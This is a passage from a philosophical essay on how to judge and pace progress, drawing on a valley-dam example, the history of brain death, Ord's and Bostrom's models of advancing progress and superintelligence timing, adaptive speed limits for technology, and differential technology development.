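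It also helps to ask exactly what people value. Godfrey-Smith (1979), in *The Value of Wilderness*, points out that people value wilderness for different reasons, which can conflict. The Roots of Progress objects that critics often switch between calling nature good in itself and calling it good for people.

Graber appealed both to the good of other species and to what people want in one interview. In 1989 he had written that some people could only hope for "the right virus" to reduce humanity. Lynch later asked him in *Soundbite* whether AIDS was that virus. Graber answered that a smaller human population would benefit almost every other species, and that whether it was desirable for humans was "a completely different issue". A humanist could agree with both statements. But he ended by asking whether we want to live on a planet without wild animals. To find out which kind of value is at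 stake, a judge can ask whether the river would still matter if nobody ever visited or missed it.

People who want to keep the valley wild also need to define "wild". Cronon (1995), in *The Trouble with Wilderness*, questions the idea that wilderness is the last place civilisation has not touched. If people have fished and burned the valley for centuries, its defenders have to explain which earlier state they want to protect.

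### Distance to an end state

Philosophers disagree about whether judging progress requires a final goal. A *goal-directed* account requires one, because it measures progress by how much closer a development brings people to a chosen end state. If the end state is electricity in every home, the dam cuts the number of homes still without it from 600 to 100. Anything that moves people further from the end state is regress.

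The Lutheran can use the same method. If his end state is a valley where everyone goes to church, the dam moves the valley further from that goal, from 50 percentage points away to 70. The two judges reach opposite verdicts with equal precision because whoever chooses the end state decides what counts as a gain.

In older, *teleological* accounts, history has a goal of its own that nobody chooses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this leaves people little room to advance or obstruct progress. Such accounts also tempt philosophers to place themselves at the end of history. Hegel, for example, divided world history into four "realms", beginning with an "Oriental" one and finishing with a "Germanic" one (Krishnan, 2025).

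### More, without a limit

Quintanilla defines progress in a way that doesn't require an end state. He calls a process progressive if some variable keeps rising over time. The process is teleologically progressive if that variable approaches a limit, and cumulatively progressive if it has no definite limit.

The number of homes with electricity has a limit. If the valley connects half of the remaining homes each year, the number connected after t years is h(t) = 1,000 − 600 × (½)^t, which approaches 1,000. If the valley increases its yearly electricity output by 100 megawatt-hours every year, output after t years is e(t) = e(0) + 100t, which grows without limit.

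Quintanilla developed this distinction for science. A new theory answers some questions and raises others, so our knowledge and our awareness of what we don't know grow together. Scientists can still tell that they know more than before without having to believe that a complete truth exists.

A process can approach a limit that nobody chose as a goal, as bacteria in a dish do, so the definition still leaves someone to choose which variable to measure. If the valley keeps building dams, the area of flooded land rises as steadily as the output of electricity. Quintanilla chooses human power to control reality, which Graber wants less of. The account counts only a fall in that variable as regress, so it would include a drought that cut the dam's output for a year, but not the loss of the river.

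### Away from a problem

The philosophers Philip Kitcher and Rahel Jaeggi measure progress by the problems people are getting away from. In *Précis*, a summary of her book *Progress and Regression*, Jaeggi (2025) points out that the inventor of the wheel was not aiming at the racing car. People solved one problem, the solution created another, and they went on to solve that. Jaeggi quotes Kitcher's view that "ethical progress is prior to ethical truth", which means that people discover what is good by making progress and don't need to know it beforehand.

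For Jaeggi, a change that solves a problem isn't necessarily progress. Her example is a farming society that starves because it hasn't rained for months. The lack of food is a *first-order problem*. If droughts come regularly and the society still builds no grain stores, its inability to respond is a *second-order problem*. A society progresses when it learns to deal with second-order problems, and regresses when something blocks that learning.

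The valley's power cuts are a first-order problem. Suppose the dam kills the fish. If the fishermen can complain, and the valley finds the cause and changes how it runs the dam, Jaeggi could call the episode progress. If the power company owns the newspaper and stops it from reporting the dead fish, she could call it regress even if the power never fails. She wants to be able to identify regress. According to a review of the book in New Left Review, she thinks people risk bad faith if they abandon the idea of progress but still complain about democratic "backsliding".

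The account is less clear about who decides what counts as a problem when people disagree, as the Lutheran and most of his neighbours do about empty pews. Jaeggi says a society's own expectations shape what its members see as a problem. Kitcher would leave the decision to a well-informed conversation among everyone affected, in which people try to see things from each other's side.

Krishnan objects that we can't use problem-solving to tell progress from regress without some view of the good life. She imagines a country that gradually adopts the ideal of the stay-at-home wife. The government pays women to have more children, and schools praise devoted mothers. As more people accept this view of what the problems are, they vote for more of the same solutions. Supporters would call this learning and opponents would call it manipulation, yet the opponents also want schools to teach that slavery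 is wrong. It is also open to dispute whether having more ways to solve problems is better, since a conservative may prefer deeper commitment within a narrower set of choices.

Krishnan is largely right, but a judge can still recognise some blocked learning without choosing between Graber's goal and the Lutheran's. Both men could object to a newspaper that hides reports of dead fish, because each needs accurate information to pursue his own goal. That isn't enough to decide whether the valley should have the dam.

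Jaeggi's account also fits societies better than devices. She says that someone who woke up able to fly would not have made progress in flying, because that person would have learned nothing. But islanders who found a crate of vaccine on a beach and used it would protect their children just as well as if they had invented it.

### Mending a patchwork

*Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) rejects the assumption that reasonable people's values would converge if they had enough time and information. It treats that assumption as an optional axiom, like Euclid's axiom about parallel lines, which geometers can replace to get a different but consistent geometry. The paper, written mostly by Google DeepMind researchers, is about how AI systems should behave among people who disagree, but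 its account of progress is general.

One account of progress uses the philosopher Richard Rorty's image of a quilt. Each patch is a community with its own values, and the stitches are the courts, legislatures, customs and habits of compromise that let communities live together. On this account, people make progress by inventing and repairing stitches, without having to make the patches match.

Under this account, a judge would look at how the valley reached its decision. Suppose a court makes the power company build the new church road and leave one tributary undammed, and everyone goes on disagreeing peacefully. The valley then gains a better way of living together along with the dam. If a bribed council forces the same dam through and opponents start sabotaging it, people in the valley have become less able to live together, which counts as regress. No single body decides what counts as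 a gain. Leibo and colleagues favour *polycentric governance*, in which overlapping authorities each have a defined role. In the valley, these might be the parish, the fishing association, the valley council and the national courts.

Leibo and colleagues answer the charge of relativism by saying that one can study rigorously which arrangements hold a society together, whatever values its communities have. But a lack of open conflict is a poor guide to whether a society is good. They accept that coercion can hold a society together, and mention the federal government's enforcement of desegregation after the US Supreme Court ruled against segregated schools in 1954. Segregation had itself been stable for decades, partly because Black Southerners who resisted it risked their lives. The ruling brought open conflict, so a judge who looked only at conflict would have recorded regress. Leibo and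 colleagues also want communities to flourish, but people disagree about what flourishing is. And a river can't go to court, so its interests count only if some person argues for them.

### How the ventilator changed the meaning of death

In the dam example so far, the valley's residents have kept their standards while their surroundings changed. Quintanilla says that new technical possibilities sometimes change moral codes and the criteria people judge by. In a possible example that Krishnan gives from Jaeggi's side of the argument, birth control, along with women's entry into paid work after the war, may have made the ideal of sexual autonomy thinkable. The mechanical ventilator is a clearer case because doctors and lawmakers wrote down the change in standards.

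Before the 1950s, doctors rarely had to decide which organ's failure amounted to death. When the brain stopped working, breathing stopped and the heart stopped soon after, so a doctor who found no breath and no pulse could certify death.

During a polio epidemic in Copenhagen in 1952, medical students kept paralysed patients alive by squeezing air into their lungs by hand, day and night. Machines then took over the work. The machines were meant for people whose muscles had failed but whose brains were healthy. They also kept the heart beating in people whose brains had been destroyed. In 1959 the French neurologists Pierre Mollaret and Maurice Goulon described 23 such patients and called their condition *coma dépassé*, a state beyond coma.

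If these patients were alive, a doctor who switched off the machine might be killing them, and a surgeon who removed a beating heart certainly would be. Whether they were alive became an urgent question after Christiaan Barnard performed the first human heart transplant in December 1967.

In August 1968 a Harvard Medical School committee, chaired by the anaesthetist Henry Beecher, proposed "irreversible coma" as a new criterion for death. The patient had to show no response even to intense pain, no reflexes, and no attempt to breathe during three minutes off the ventilator. A flat recording of the brain's electrical activity would help to confirm the diagnosis. Doctors had to repeat the tests at least 24 hours later and rule out extreme cold and sedative drugs, which can produce the same signs. The committee told them to declare death before switching off the ventilator, so that the law would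 not still consider the patient alive when they did so.

Kansas put brain death into law in 1970. A 1981 model law, which most American states have adopted in some form, recognises death either when circulation and breathing have irreversibly stopped or when the whole brain has irreversibly stopped working.

The change affects how we judge the ventilator. Suppose 100 patients would all have died without it. With it, 60 recover, 15 lose all brain function while their hearts go on beating, and 25 die anyway. The ventilator has kept 75 people alive by the old criterion and 60 by the new one, so it is an improvement either way. But by the old criterion, taking a heart from one of the 15 to save someone else kills a patient, while by the new one the donor is already dead.

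### How values change

The Dutch philosopher Tsjalling Swierstra uses the term *techno-moral change* for the way technology and morality alter each other. People who assess a future technology by today's morals alone may misjudge it, because the technology may change those morals. He and his colleagues therefore suggest writing scenarios in which technology and morals both change.

In 2022, Ibo van de Poel and Olya Kudina drew on the work of the American philosopher John Dewey to propose how technology can change values. They treat values as tools that people carry over from past experience and use to evaluate things. A new technology can create a situation that people can't clearly judge with their existing values, so they have to work out an answer. They may reach a new judgement about that situation only, revise a general value, or develop a new one. On this account, the ventilated patients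 presented such a situation. Doctors and lawmakers kept the rule against killing but changed their view of which patients were still alive.

This process can start early. Kudina and Peter-Paul Verbeek studied the comments on an online video about Google Glass, a pair of glasses with a built-in camera, and found that people were already renegotiating what privacy meant.

Explaining how a value changed doesn't show that the change was for the better, because people may have stopped minding a loss. The philosopher Jon Elster compared this to the fable of the fox that can't reach the grapes and decides they are sour. A preference is *adaptive* in this sense if a person has come to want less because less is available. If 600 of the valley's residents miss the river in the dam's first year and only 50 of the same people miss it ten years later, a survey can't show whether the dam has made up for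 the loss or they have resigned themselves to it.

One test is whether people want the old option again when it becomes available. Draining the reservoir to find out would be expensive, but a judge could ask people who have lived both with and without a wild river. She could also tell residents how their indifference may have arisen and see whether they remain indifferent. Adaptation is not always a mistake. A climber who takes up painting after losing a leg may come to love it, and may still love it when reminded why he started.

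### Old values, new values or both

If a judge uses the old values, a technology can't gain approval by changing what people value. The power company can't defend its dam by pointing to children who never saw the river. But the old values may not settle the question, as with the ventilated patients, or they may have been wrong. Krishnan reports that Jaeggi counts the outlawing of rape within marriage as progress. When women earned their own money, people could stop thinking of marriage as a man's ownership of a woman. Someone who judged by the old idea of marriage would have to count that change as a loss.

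People formed the new values with experience of the technology, which is a reason to judge by them. But a technology could then count as progress just by changing people enough. For example, a drug that made everyone content to obey could count as progress because it would be very popular with those who took it.

Both weaknesses appear if we compare what two groups would choose, people who live with a technology and people who live without it.

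| | Those without it would want it | Those without it would refuse it |
|---|---|---|
| **Those with it would keep it** | It passes under both sets of values | Each group prefers its own world |
| **Those with it would give it up** | Each group prefers the other's world | It fails under both sets of values |

When people with a technology and people without it each prefer their own world, approval from those who have it is weak evidence of progress, because the technology may have produced that approval. Their regret would be stronger evidence against progress, because it goes against what they are used to. This is one reason to take seriously the students who used TikTok every month and would have paid to have it switched off for everyone.

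A cautious judge might accept only developments that pass under both the old and the new values. The ventilator passes easily. Transplants from donors whose hearts are still beating would not have passed in 1968, and patients who needed a heart would have died because of the judge's caution. The rule can also approve something bad if both sets of values overlook the same harm. If neither generation cares about wild rivers, a dam that destroys one for a small gain passes.

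If a development passes under both the old values and the new ones, that is good grounds for calling it progress, but requiring both would be too strict. When it passes only under the new values, the judge should ask whether the values changed because people learned something or merely because they got used to the development, and whether those who argued for the change stood to gain.

Brain death has a mixed record by these tests. Doctors had learned that patients who met the criteria did not wake up. But the Harvard committee's stated reasons for a new definition of death were the burden on families and hospitals, including the need for beds, and the controversy over obtaining organs. The philosopher Hans Jonas objected that the demand for organs should not influence where anyone draws the line between life and death. In 1998 the neurologist Alan Shewmon collected about 175 cases of people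 whose bodies had survived for at least a week after the diagnosis, one of them for more than 14 years. Critics questioned some of the diagnoses, but the cases weakened a common argument for the new definition, that a body soon stops functioning without a working brain.

Since 1991, New Jersey has allowed families to refuse a declaration of brain death that would violate the patient's religious beliefs. California certified 13-year-old Jahi McMath as dead in December 2013, after complications from throat surgery. Her family moved her to New Jersey, where she was legally alive until June 2018. Leibo and colleagues might see the two laws as neighbouring patches. The arrangement is workable because one family's refusal affects other people fairly little, apart from using a hospital bed and nursing care. Households in the valley can't each choose in this way, because the reservoir takes the river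 from all of them.

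## Decide whether sooner is better

Even if a development is worth having, it may not be worth speeding up. Suppose a new bridge will save a town £1 million a year for 50 years. Having the bridge is worth £50 million, but opening it a month early is worth only about £83,000. If the concrete needs that month to set, and opening early adds a 1% chance that the bridge collapses straight away, the town would lose £500,000 on average to gain £83,000, not counting any deaths or injuries.

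*Advancing progress* means making developments arrive sooner than they otherwise would. A judge can call the bridge progress by comparing it with no bridge, but deciding whether to advance it requires comparing having it now with having it later, which usually makes the benefit much smaller. For example, the philosopher Toby Ord points out in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory* that farming began independently in at least five parts of the world. The first farmers therefore probably brought forward something that would have happened anyway.

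### All progress, a year earlier

In *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), Ord imagines all progress happening a year earlier, including progress in science, technology, the economy and moral norms. Life in each year would then be as good as it would otherwise have been a year later. If life generally improves over time, most years would be better, which seems to show that sooner is better.

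Ord argues that whether it is better for progress to come sooner depends on how humanity ends. The end may be *exogenous*, coming on a date that progress doesn't change, such as when the sun burns out. Advancing progress by a year then replaces a year at today's quality of life with an extra year at the final quality, which may be much higher. Or the end may be *endogenous*, coming when progress reaches a certain point. If someone eventually invents a weapon that soon kills everybody, advancing progress by a year also brings that invention forward by a year, so people lose a year at today's quality of life and nothing replaces it.

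Suppose humanity has five years left, and quality of life rises from 1 to 5.

| | Quality of life in each year | Total |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 15 |
| Progress a year earlier, fixed end | 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 20 |
| Progress a year earlier, end also a year earlier | 2, 3, 4, 5 | 14 |
| Progress a year later, fixed end | 1, 1, 2, 3, 4 | 11 |
| Progress a year later, end also a year later | 1, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 16 |

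If humanity's end date is fixed, advancing progress by a year adds a year worth 6 and removes one worth 1, a gain of 5. If the end also comes a year earlier, people lose the year worth 1 and gain nothing. Ord compares this to skipping an early track on an album that gets better as it goes on. The listener reaches the best songs sooner but hears one fewer song.

For small advances, Ord gives two approximate formulas for the change in total value:

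fixed end: (v_τ − v₀) × δt

moving end: −v₀ × δt

Here v₀ is the quality of life now, v_τ is the quality at the end, and δt is the length of the advance. Neither formula includes the length of humanity's future, so advancing progress by a year is worth no more to a species with a billion years left than to one with a million, unless the longer future also reaches a higher quality of life. If quality stayed at 3 every year, advancing progress by a year would gain nothing if the end were fixed and lose 3 if the end moved too.

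Ord accepts that progress has made lives better on average, and that it may be better than standing still and worth protecting if it is fragile. But he objects that historians can establish all this without learning whether progress also brings the end closer. Economists have tended to miss this problem because they often model a future that never ends, where advancing progress always brings forward another, better year. Ord does not claim that advancing progress is bad, or try to judge which kind of end is more likely.

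### Betting on the kind of end

Nobody knows which kind of end humanity will have, but the uncertainty doesn't make the two possibilities cancel out. Let p be the probability of a fixed end. In the five-year example, advancing progress by a year changes the total on average by

5p − 1 × (1 − p) = 6p − 1

This is positive whenever p is above one sixth. Ord makes the same point with an example in which the final year is ten times as good as the present one and a 10% chance of a fixed end is enough. He calls this a promising way to save the case for advancing progress.

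A blog post, *A longtermist case for advancing technological progress*, argues that people should bet on civilisation having a fixed end, meaning one caused by something outside its control, because most of the value lies in those futures. A civilisation that destroys itself was probably less wise than one that survives until a fixed end, and it probably also ended earlier and had spread less widely. The post concedes that the bet could fail if self-inflicted ends were 15 times as likely as fixed ones and futures with a fixed end were only 10 times as valuable.

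In Ord's model, someone who wrongly advances progress loses only one year at today's quality, however long and good the future would have been, so it is a mistake to compare the total value of each future. Even at odds of 15 to 1 against a fixed end, advancing progress is worthwhile if the final year would be more than 16 times as good as this one.

This bet also assumes that going faster doesn't change the chance of disaster. In the five-year example, bringing the end forward reduces the total of 15 by 1, while raising the chance of losing everything by ten percentage points would reduce the expected total by 1.5. With millions of years at stake, even a tiny change in that chance would matter far more than gaining or losing a year.

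### Risks of waiting and risks of arriving

One reply to Ord is that technology can postpone humanity's end, for example by letting us deflect an asteroid. Ord finds this intriguing but doubts that the benefit is large, because the fossil record suggests that natural disasters have less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending humanity in any century. Progress seems to have added larger risks than that.

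The reply is stronger if dangerous technologies already exist. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) examines how the speed of technological development affects the chance of ever having an *existential catastrophe*, one that kills everyone or does comparable permanent damage. The paper distinguishes state risks from transition risks, a distinction Goff (2025) explains clearly. A *state risk* applies as long as a society stays at a given level of technology, like the risk of nuclear war in a world with nuclear weapons. A *transition risk* comes from inventing something new and disappears once the technology is established.

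Faster development reduces state risk because a society spends less time at each level. Suppose a society spends ten years at a level with a 0.1% yearly risk of catastrophe, then ten at a level with a 0.5% yearly risk, before becoming safe. The total risk is about 1% + 5% = 6%. At twice the speed, it spends five years at each level, and the total falls to about 3%.

The faster society is nevertheless in more danger at first, because it reaches the dangerous level sooner. Its risk over the first ten years is about 3%, compared with 1% for the slower one. Rapid progress may therefore have made the present decade more dangerous, but that alone wouldn't show that going slower would be safer overall.

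Trammell and Aschenbrenner's second reason is that richer societies are willing to give up more for safety. An extra pound of consumption matters less to people who already have plenty, and they have a more valuable future to protect. Risk may therefore rise as a society develops and fall once it is rich enough, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner call an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after Kuznets's similar curve for inequality. Faster growth makes the safer period arrive sooner.

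A commenter on an earlier version of the research, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, objects that countries also build dangerous technology because they fear being conquered, and that they may fear this just as much when they are rich. This objection seems to me to limit the second reason, but not the first.

State risk can also reverse the result in Ord's model. Suppose the first of the five years carries a chance q of a catastrophe that destroys the other four, which are worth 14 in total. Carrying on as before is then worth 1 + 14 × (1 − q) on average. If advancing progress by a year skips both the first year and its risk, it is worth 14 even with a moving end, so advancing is better whenever q is above 1/14, or about 7%. If the later years were worth a million times as much as the first, any risk above one in a million would be enough. Ord accepts that skipping some of the risk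 could make an advance worthwhile.

Speed doesn't help in the same way with transition risk. Doing dangerous experiments sooner leaves the total risk unchanged if each one carries a fixed risk, but raises it if rushing makes each one riskier. In that case, Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the safest speed may be limited, but is still above zero as long as there is any state risk (newer version of their paper, quoted in 2PM's *Strategy*, 2026).

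A simple formula shows why. Let x be the speed of development, with 1 as the normal speed, and suppose the total risk in per cent is roughly

6/x + 1.5x

The state risk from the example above is 6% at normal speed and is inversely proportional to speed. The transition risk is 1.5% at normal speed and rises in proportion to speed. The total is 7.5% at normal speed, 6% at double speed and 7.5% again at four times normal speed, so double speed is safest. If the transition risk were 24% at normal speed instead, half speed would be safest.

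According to the abstract of that newer version, which appears in Marginal Revolution's *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025), the safest growth rate is typically positive and "may easily be high". This is a good argument against permanently stopping all development in a world that already has nuclear weapons, but a weaker one for going faster than today, because nobody has measured the two terms. The argument also depends on a safe level existing, because if the yearly risk never falls below some fixed amount above zero, catastrophe comes eventually at any speed. And it concerns technology as a whole, while changing the order in which technologies arrive might reduce risk more than changing their overall speed.

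### What delay costs people now alive

The argument so far has been about humanity as a whole, but individuals also die waiting for technologies that could have saved them. If a drug that would save 1,000 lives a year arrives two years late, 2,000 people die who could have lived. Nobody can identify those people, so regulators are less likely to hear about them than about the victims of a drug that arrived too early, whose names and relatives are known.

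The philosopher Nick Bostrom applies this reasoning to an extreme case in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He asks when it would be best to launch *superintelligence*, AI far more capable than people, if only the interests of people now alive counted. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year, so he compares the launch to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient.

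His simplest model gives people 40 more years of life without superintelligence. If a launch succeeds, he assumes that medicine could keep everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everybody, launching now raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

so any risk below about 97% would be acceptable. The result depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If a successful launch added only 20 years, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%.

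Bostrom then allows for waiting. Each year of safety research makes a launch less dangerous, but some people die before it happens. The best time to wait, in years, is

t = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

where p₀ is the risk of launching today and r is the rate at which research reduces it. The yearly risk of death is m₀ before a launch and m₁ after a successful one. If the logarithm is negative, it is best to launch at once. With a starting risk of 20% that falls by a tenth each year, the answer is about eight months.

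The answer depends heavily on whose deaths count. Suppose a launch today has a 5% chance of killing everyone, and research cuts that risk by a tenth each year. Waiting one year lowers the risk by half a percentage point. On Bostrom's figures, an average person has a 2.5% chance of dying that year anyway, so for her own sake she should prefer to launch now. But suppose the aim is humanity's survival, and the only danger in waiting is a 0.2% yearly risk of extinction from another cause. Waiting is then worthwhile until the launch risk falls to just under 2%, which takes about nine years.

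Even then, some risk is acceptable. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) weighs the risk of launching AGI against the background risk of waiting. He was surprised by how easily risks of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity. By contrast, Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, find that in some cases the person in their model would prefer never to develop transformative AI.

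People alive today also differ in their interests. Waiting is worst for the old and the sick, and people with miserable lives have the least to lose from a gamble, so Bostrom says that giving priority to the worst off favours an earlier launch. But few people would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining years or killed them immediately. When he allows for such caution, the best waiting times get somewhat longer.

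The mathematician Olle Häggström rejects Bostrom's conclusion. In *Full speed ahead*, he calls the case for accelerating AI "abhorrent" in present circumstances. He is 58 and worries that AI may kill him before he reaches 65, so he has a personal stake in the outcome too. Bostrom's arithmetic can't settle their disagreement, because it depends on assumed values for the risk of launching and the rate of safety progress, and people disagree about both.

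Bostrom says that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy, and he lists ways a badly designed delay could backfire, for instance by moving the work to less careful developers. According to the preface to an online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the best timing all things considered would also have to account for other important factors, including the risk to humanity's whole future.

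### Discounting the future

Economists often *discount* the future, giving a benefit less weight the later it comes. This makes sense for money, because people can invest what they receive sooner, but it is harder to justify for well-being itself. Ord cites evidence that people choosing between benefits to others, such as future generations, are roughly indifferent to when the benefits arrive.

Discounting can reverse the verdict on advancing progress. If each year in the earlier example counts 10% less than the one before, the original five years are worth

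1 + 1.8 + 2.43 + 2.92 + 3.28 = 11.4

and the four years with a moving end are worth

2 + 2.7 + 3.24 + 3.65 = 11.6

Without discounting, the totals were 15 for leaving things alone and 14 for going faster. With discounting, going faster has the higher total because the good years come sooner, even though the people in the example still live through one year fewer. At a discount rate of only 5%, leaving things alone would still have the higher total. Ord finds it troubling to defend progress in this way, since it takes from the future to benefit the present.

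Discounting doesn't always favour speed, though. The table gives the waiting times Bostrom finds best if a launch today would have a 50% chance of killing everyone.

| Yearly fall in launch risk | No discounting | 3% discount rate | 3% discount rate, and life after launch twice as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Never launch | Launch now |
| 1% | Launch now | 29.1 years | Launch now |
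| 10% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | 6.7 years |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3.9 years | 3.2 years |

In the second column of results, discounting favours delay because the centuries that a successful launch might add are mostly far away, while the years that a failed launch would destroy are close. But if life after the launch is also much better, impatient people want to reach it sooner, so discounting can favour an earlier launch instead. If safety research progresses very slowly, waiting is sometimes pointless, and if it progresses very fast, a long wait is unnecessary. The discount rate matters much less when safety is improving quickly.

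### Going slower in order to learn

Even without any risk of extinction, people may want a slower pace so they can find out what a technology does before they depend on it. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described what is now called the *Collingridge dilemma*. While a technology is new, people can easily change it but don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so much depends on it that changing it is slow and expensive.

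Leaded petrol fits this pattern. In 1925 the country could have switched to another fuel fairly cheaply, but nobody knew what small amounts of lead did to children. By the time researchers found out, switching meant changing millions of cars and the refining industry, and the lead already in the soil was hard to remove. Collingridge advised favouring technologies that people can correct cheaply if they turn out to be wrong.

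Suppose ten towns are considering a new lining for their water pipes. Once installed, the lining can't be removed. There is an 80% chance that it is safe, in which case it saves each town £1 million a year. Otherwise it costs each town £6 million a year in illness. Either way, the effects end ten years from now. The table shows the results in millions of pounds, assuming a year is enough to learn whether the lining is safe.

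| Plan | If safe | If harmful | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line all ten towns' pipes now | +100 | −600 | −40 |
| Line one town's pipes, then decide after a year | +91 | −60 | +60.8 |
| Wait a year for evidence from elsewhere, then decide | +90 | 0 | +72 |

Going slowly turns a bad bet into a good one. But if the chance of harm were only 1%, lining all the pipes at once would be worth £93 million on average, and the one-town trial only about £89.5 million, because the savings lost during the trial would exceed the harm it prevented. The third plan works only if people learn something while they wait. If nobody anywhere is using the lining, the towns may know no more after a year than they did at the start.

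### Speed limits that follow the evidence

In *Technology Speed Limits*, the economists Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) analyse both ways of learning together. People learn *by doing* when they use a technology on a larger scale, and *by waiting* when time passes at the same scale. Some harms appear only after a technology has been in widespread use for a long time. In their model, the technology is either good or bad for society, and no one can reduce its scale once it has grown.

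The developer knows at least as much as the regulator and may know much more. The regulator doesn't know how the developer learns or exactly how much the developer stands to gain, but it knows the developer's interests are skewed towards taking risks, because the developer captures a large part of the gains or escapes part of the harm.

Suppose a good technology is worth +10 to society and +5 to the developer, and a bad one is worth −10 to society and −1 to the developer. If there is a 30% chance that the technology is good, its expected value is −4 for society but +0.8 for the developer, so the developer goes ahead. Society would want the developer to stop if the chance were below one half, but the developer would choose to stop only if it were below one sixth.

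Koh and Sanguanmoo's solution is an *adaptive speed limit*. At each date the regulator sets a maximum scale, based on what it has learned so far. The developer can choose any scale up to that limit without charge, but may not go above it. To find the limit, the regulator works out how far it would expand the technology if it controlled it directly and had only its own information.

The paper proves that no other policy in its model gives a better worst-case guarantee. If the developer has no private information, the regulator can't do better than the path it would have chosen itself. A developer that knows more may go slower than the limit. Society can trust that caution, because a developer that cares too little about harm would slow down only if the news was bad enough for society to want it to slow down too.

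The limit has to change as people learn more. In the water pipe example, a permanent limit of one town would waste most of the savings if the lining proved safe, while allowing all ten towns to begin next year would be disastrous if the lining proved harmful. Koh and Sanguanmoo also show that, of the policies with the best guarantee, the adaptive limit is the only one the regulator would never have reason to abandon later. This matters because developers may not take a rule seriously if they expect the regulator to drop it. Bostrom similarly concludes that when tests can reveal how dangerous a system is, the best plan is a rule for responding to the results, with no launch date fixed in advance.

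Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman study a similar problem in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), but in their model society learns about the danger by waiting. The best policy is to adopt the technology gradually, usually speeding up as time passes without a disaster. Firms adopt it too fast because they don't bear all the harm. If the possible damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity, faster improvement can be a reason to adopt it more slowly.

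In both models, firms may move too fast, but the reasons for using a technology on a small scale differ. If people learn only by waiting, they learn nothing extra from a small trial and run it for its immediate benefits. If they also learn by doing, the trial produces information, and a complete ban may keep everyone ignorant. The towns' second and third plans differ in the same way.

Delay is more valuable still when people can use the time to make the technology safer as well as to learn about it. Koh and Sanguanmoo add this to their model by letting a bad technology become good at some rate, which may be slower once the technology is in wide use. An adaptive speed limit is still the best policy, but the regulator has to allow for the chance of a remedy when setting it. If the towns' year of waiting also gave researchers a 50% chance of finding a way to make a harmful lining safe, the third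 plan's average value would rise from £72 million to £81 million.

Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limits should be, who should set them and how to enforce them. An adaptive limit also needs someone to keep collecting evidence. The official investigation of leaded petrol, for example, lapsed while sales continued.

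## Sort technologies by their effect on risk

Suppose laboratories learn to make a deadly new virus in 2040, and a vaccine against it is ready in 2050. If there is a 1% chance each year until then that someone releases the virus, the total risk is nearly 10%. If all progress came five years earlier, the dates would be 2035 and 2045, and the risk would be the same. Bringing only the vaccine forward by five years would cut the risk to about 5%.

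*Differential technology development* means changing the order in which technologies arrive so that those that reduce risk come before those that raise it. People who disagree about what makes a life go well can often still agree that a vaccine, for example, should come first. But they need to know in advance which technologies reduce risk, and to have some way to change when each one arrives.

### From two kinds of technology to four

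Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) introduced the idea as a response to the weakness of bans. Bostrom argues that nobody can reliably stop a technology with large commercial potential, at least if it doesn't need rare materials or big factories. An imperfect ban is sometimes good enough, as with chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, but a single breach of a ban on machines that copy themselves in the wild could kill everyone. People can still affect how fast different technologies arrive, so he recommends slowing the "implementation" of dangerous ones and speeding up that of useful ones, above all any that make other technologies less hazardous. In biology, that means promoting vaccines, antiviral drugs and sensors while delaying biological weapons for as long as possible.

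*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) considers whether there is some level of technology at which civilisation almost certainly faces devastation. It restates the principle to give special weight to existential risks and to include those that come from nature, so a telescope that tracks asteroids now counts as protective, as does a vaccine against an engineered virus. The new version is also about slowing the "development" of dangerous technologies, where the 2002 version was about slowing their "implementation". Read literally, the later version covers research, while the earlier one might have let researchers invent a dangerous technology as long as nobody used it.

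Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022) made the principle more precise in *Differential technology development*. They start from climate policy, where governments promoted low-emission technologies to provide energy with less harm, and propose doing the same for other risks. Earlier work on responsible innovation had mostly tried to shape one technology at a time, whereas they ask how technologies affect each other's risks and whether changing the technologies' relative timing would help. A revised version appeared in a journal in 2024 as *Risk-sensitive innovation*.

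In place of Bostrom's two kinds of technology, Sandbrink and colleagues define four. The table applies them to two hazards.

| Class | What it does | Climate change | Engineered viruses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-increasing | Causes harm gradually, or could cause a catastrophe | Coal-fired power station | Experiments that make a virus spread more easily |
| Safety | Reduces harm by modifying the risky technology | Equipment that captures the station's carbon | A weak point that researchers build into the virus |
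| Defensive | Reduces the risk without modifying the risky technology | Sea wall | Vaccine against the whole family of viruses |
| Substitute | Gives similar benefits with less risk | Solar panels | Experiments on a version that can't reproduce |

The boundaries are not always sharp. In his chapter *Differential Technology Development*, Sandberg, a member of the same team, classes seat belts and crumple zones as defensive because they leave the basic car unchanged. But a car designer might say that a crumple zone changes the car a good deal.

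Who has to cooperate matters more. A safety technology works only if the owner of the risky technology installs it and uses it properly. In the 1960s the United States began fitting nuclear weapons with *permissive action links*, electronic locks that need a code. Sandberg notes that the armed forces resented the locks, were slow to adopt them, and may have set the codes to all zeros. People at risk can use a defensive technology themselves, as a coastal town does when it builds a sea wall. A substitute needs customers who prefer it to the original.

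Reducing risk can also do more harm than good. A post written for Convergence Analysis, a research organisation, gives the example of delaying a technology that carries a minute risk and would greatly improve people's lives. The delay would count as differential development but would still be a mistake. Sandbrink and colleagues accept this point, and call their approach "one lens" for finding options that people should then assess more broadly.

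### Foreseeing effects and changing dates

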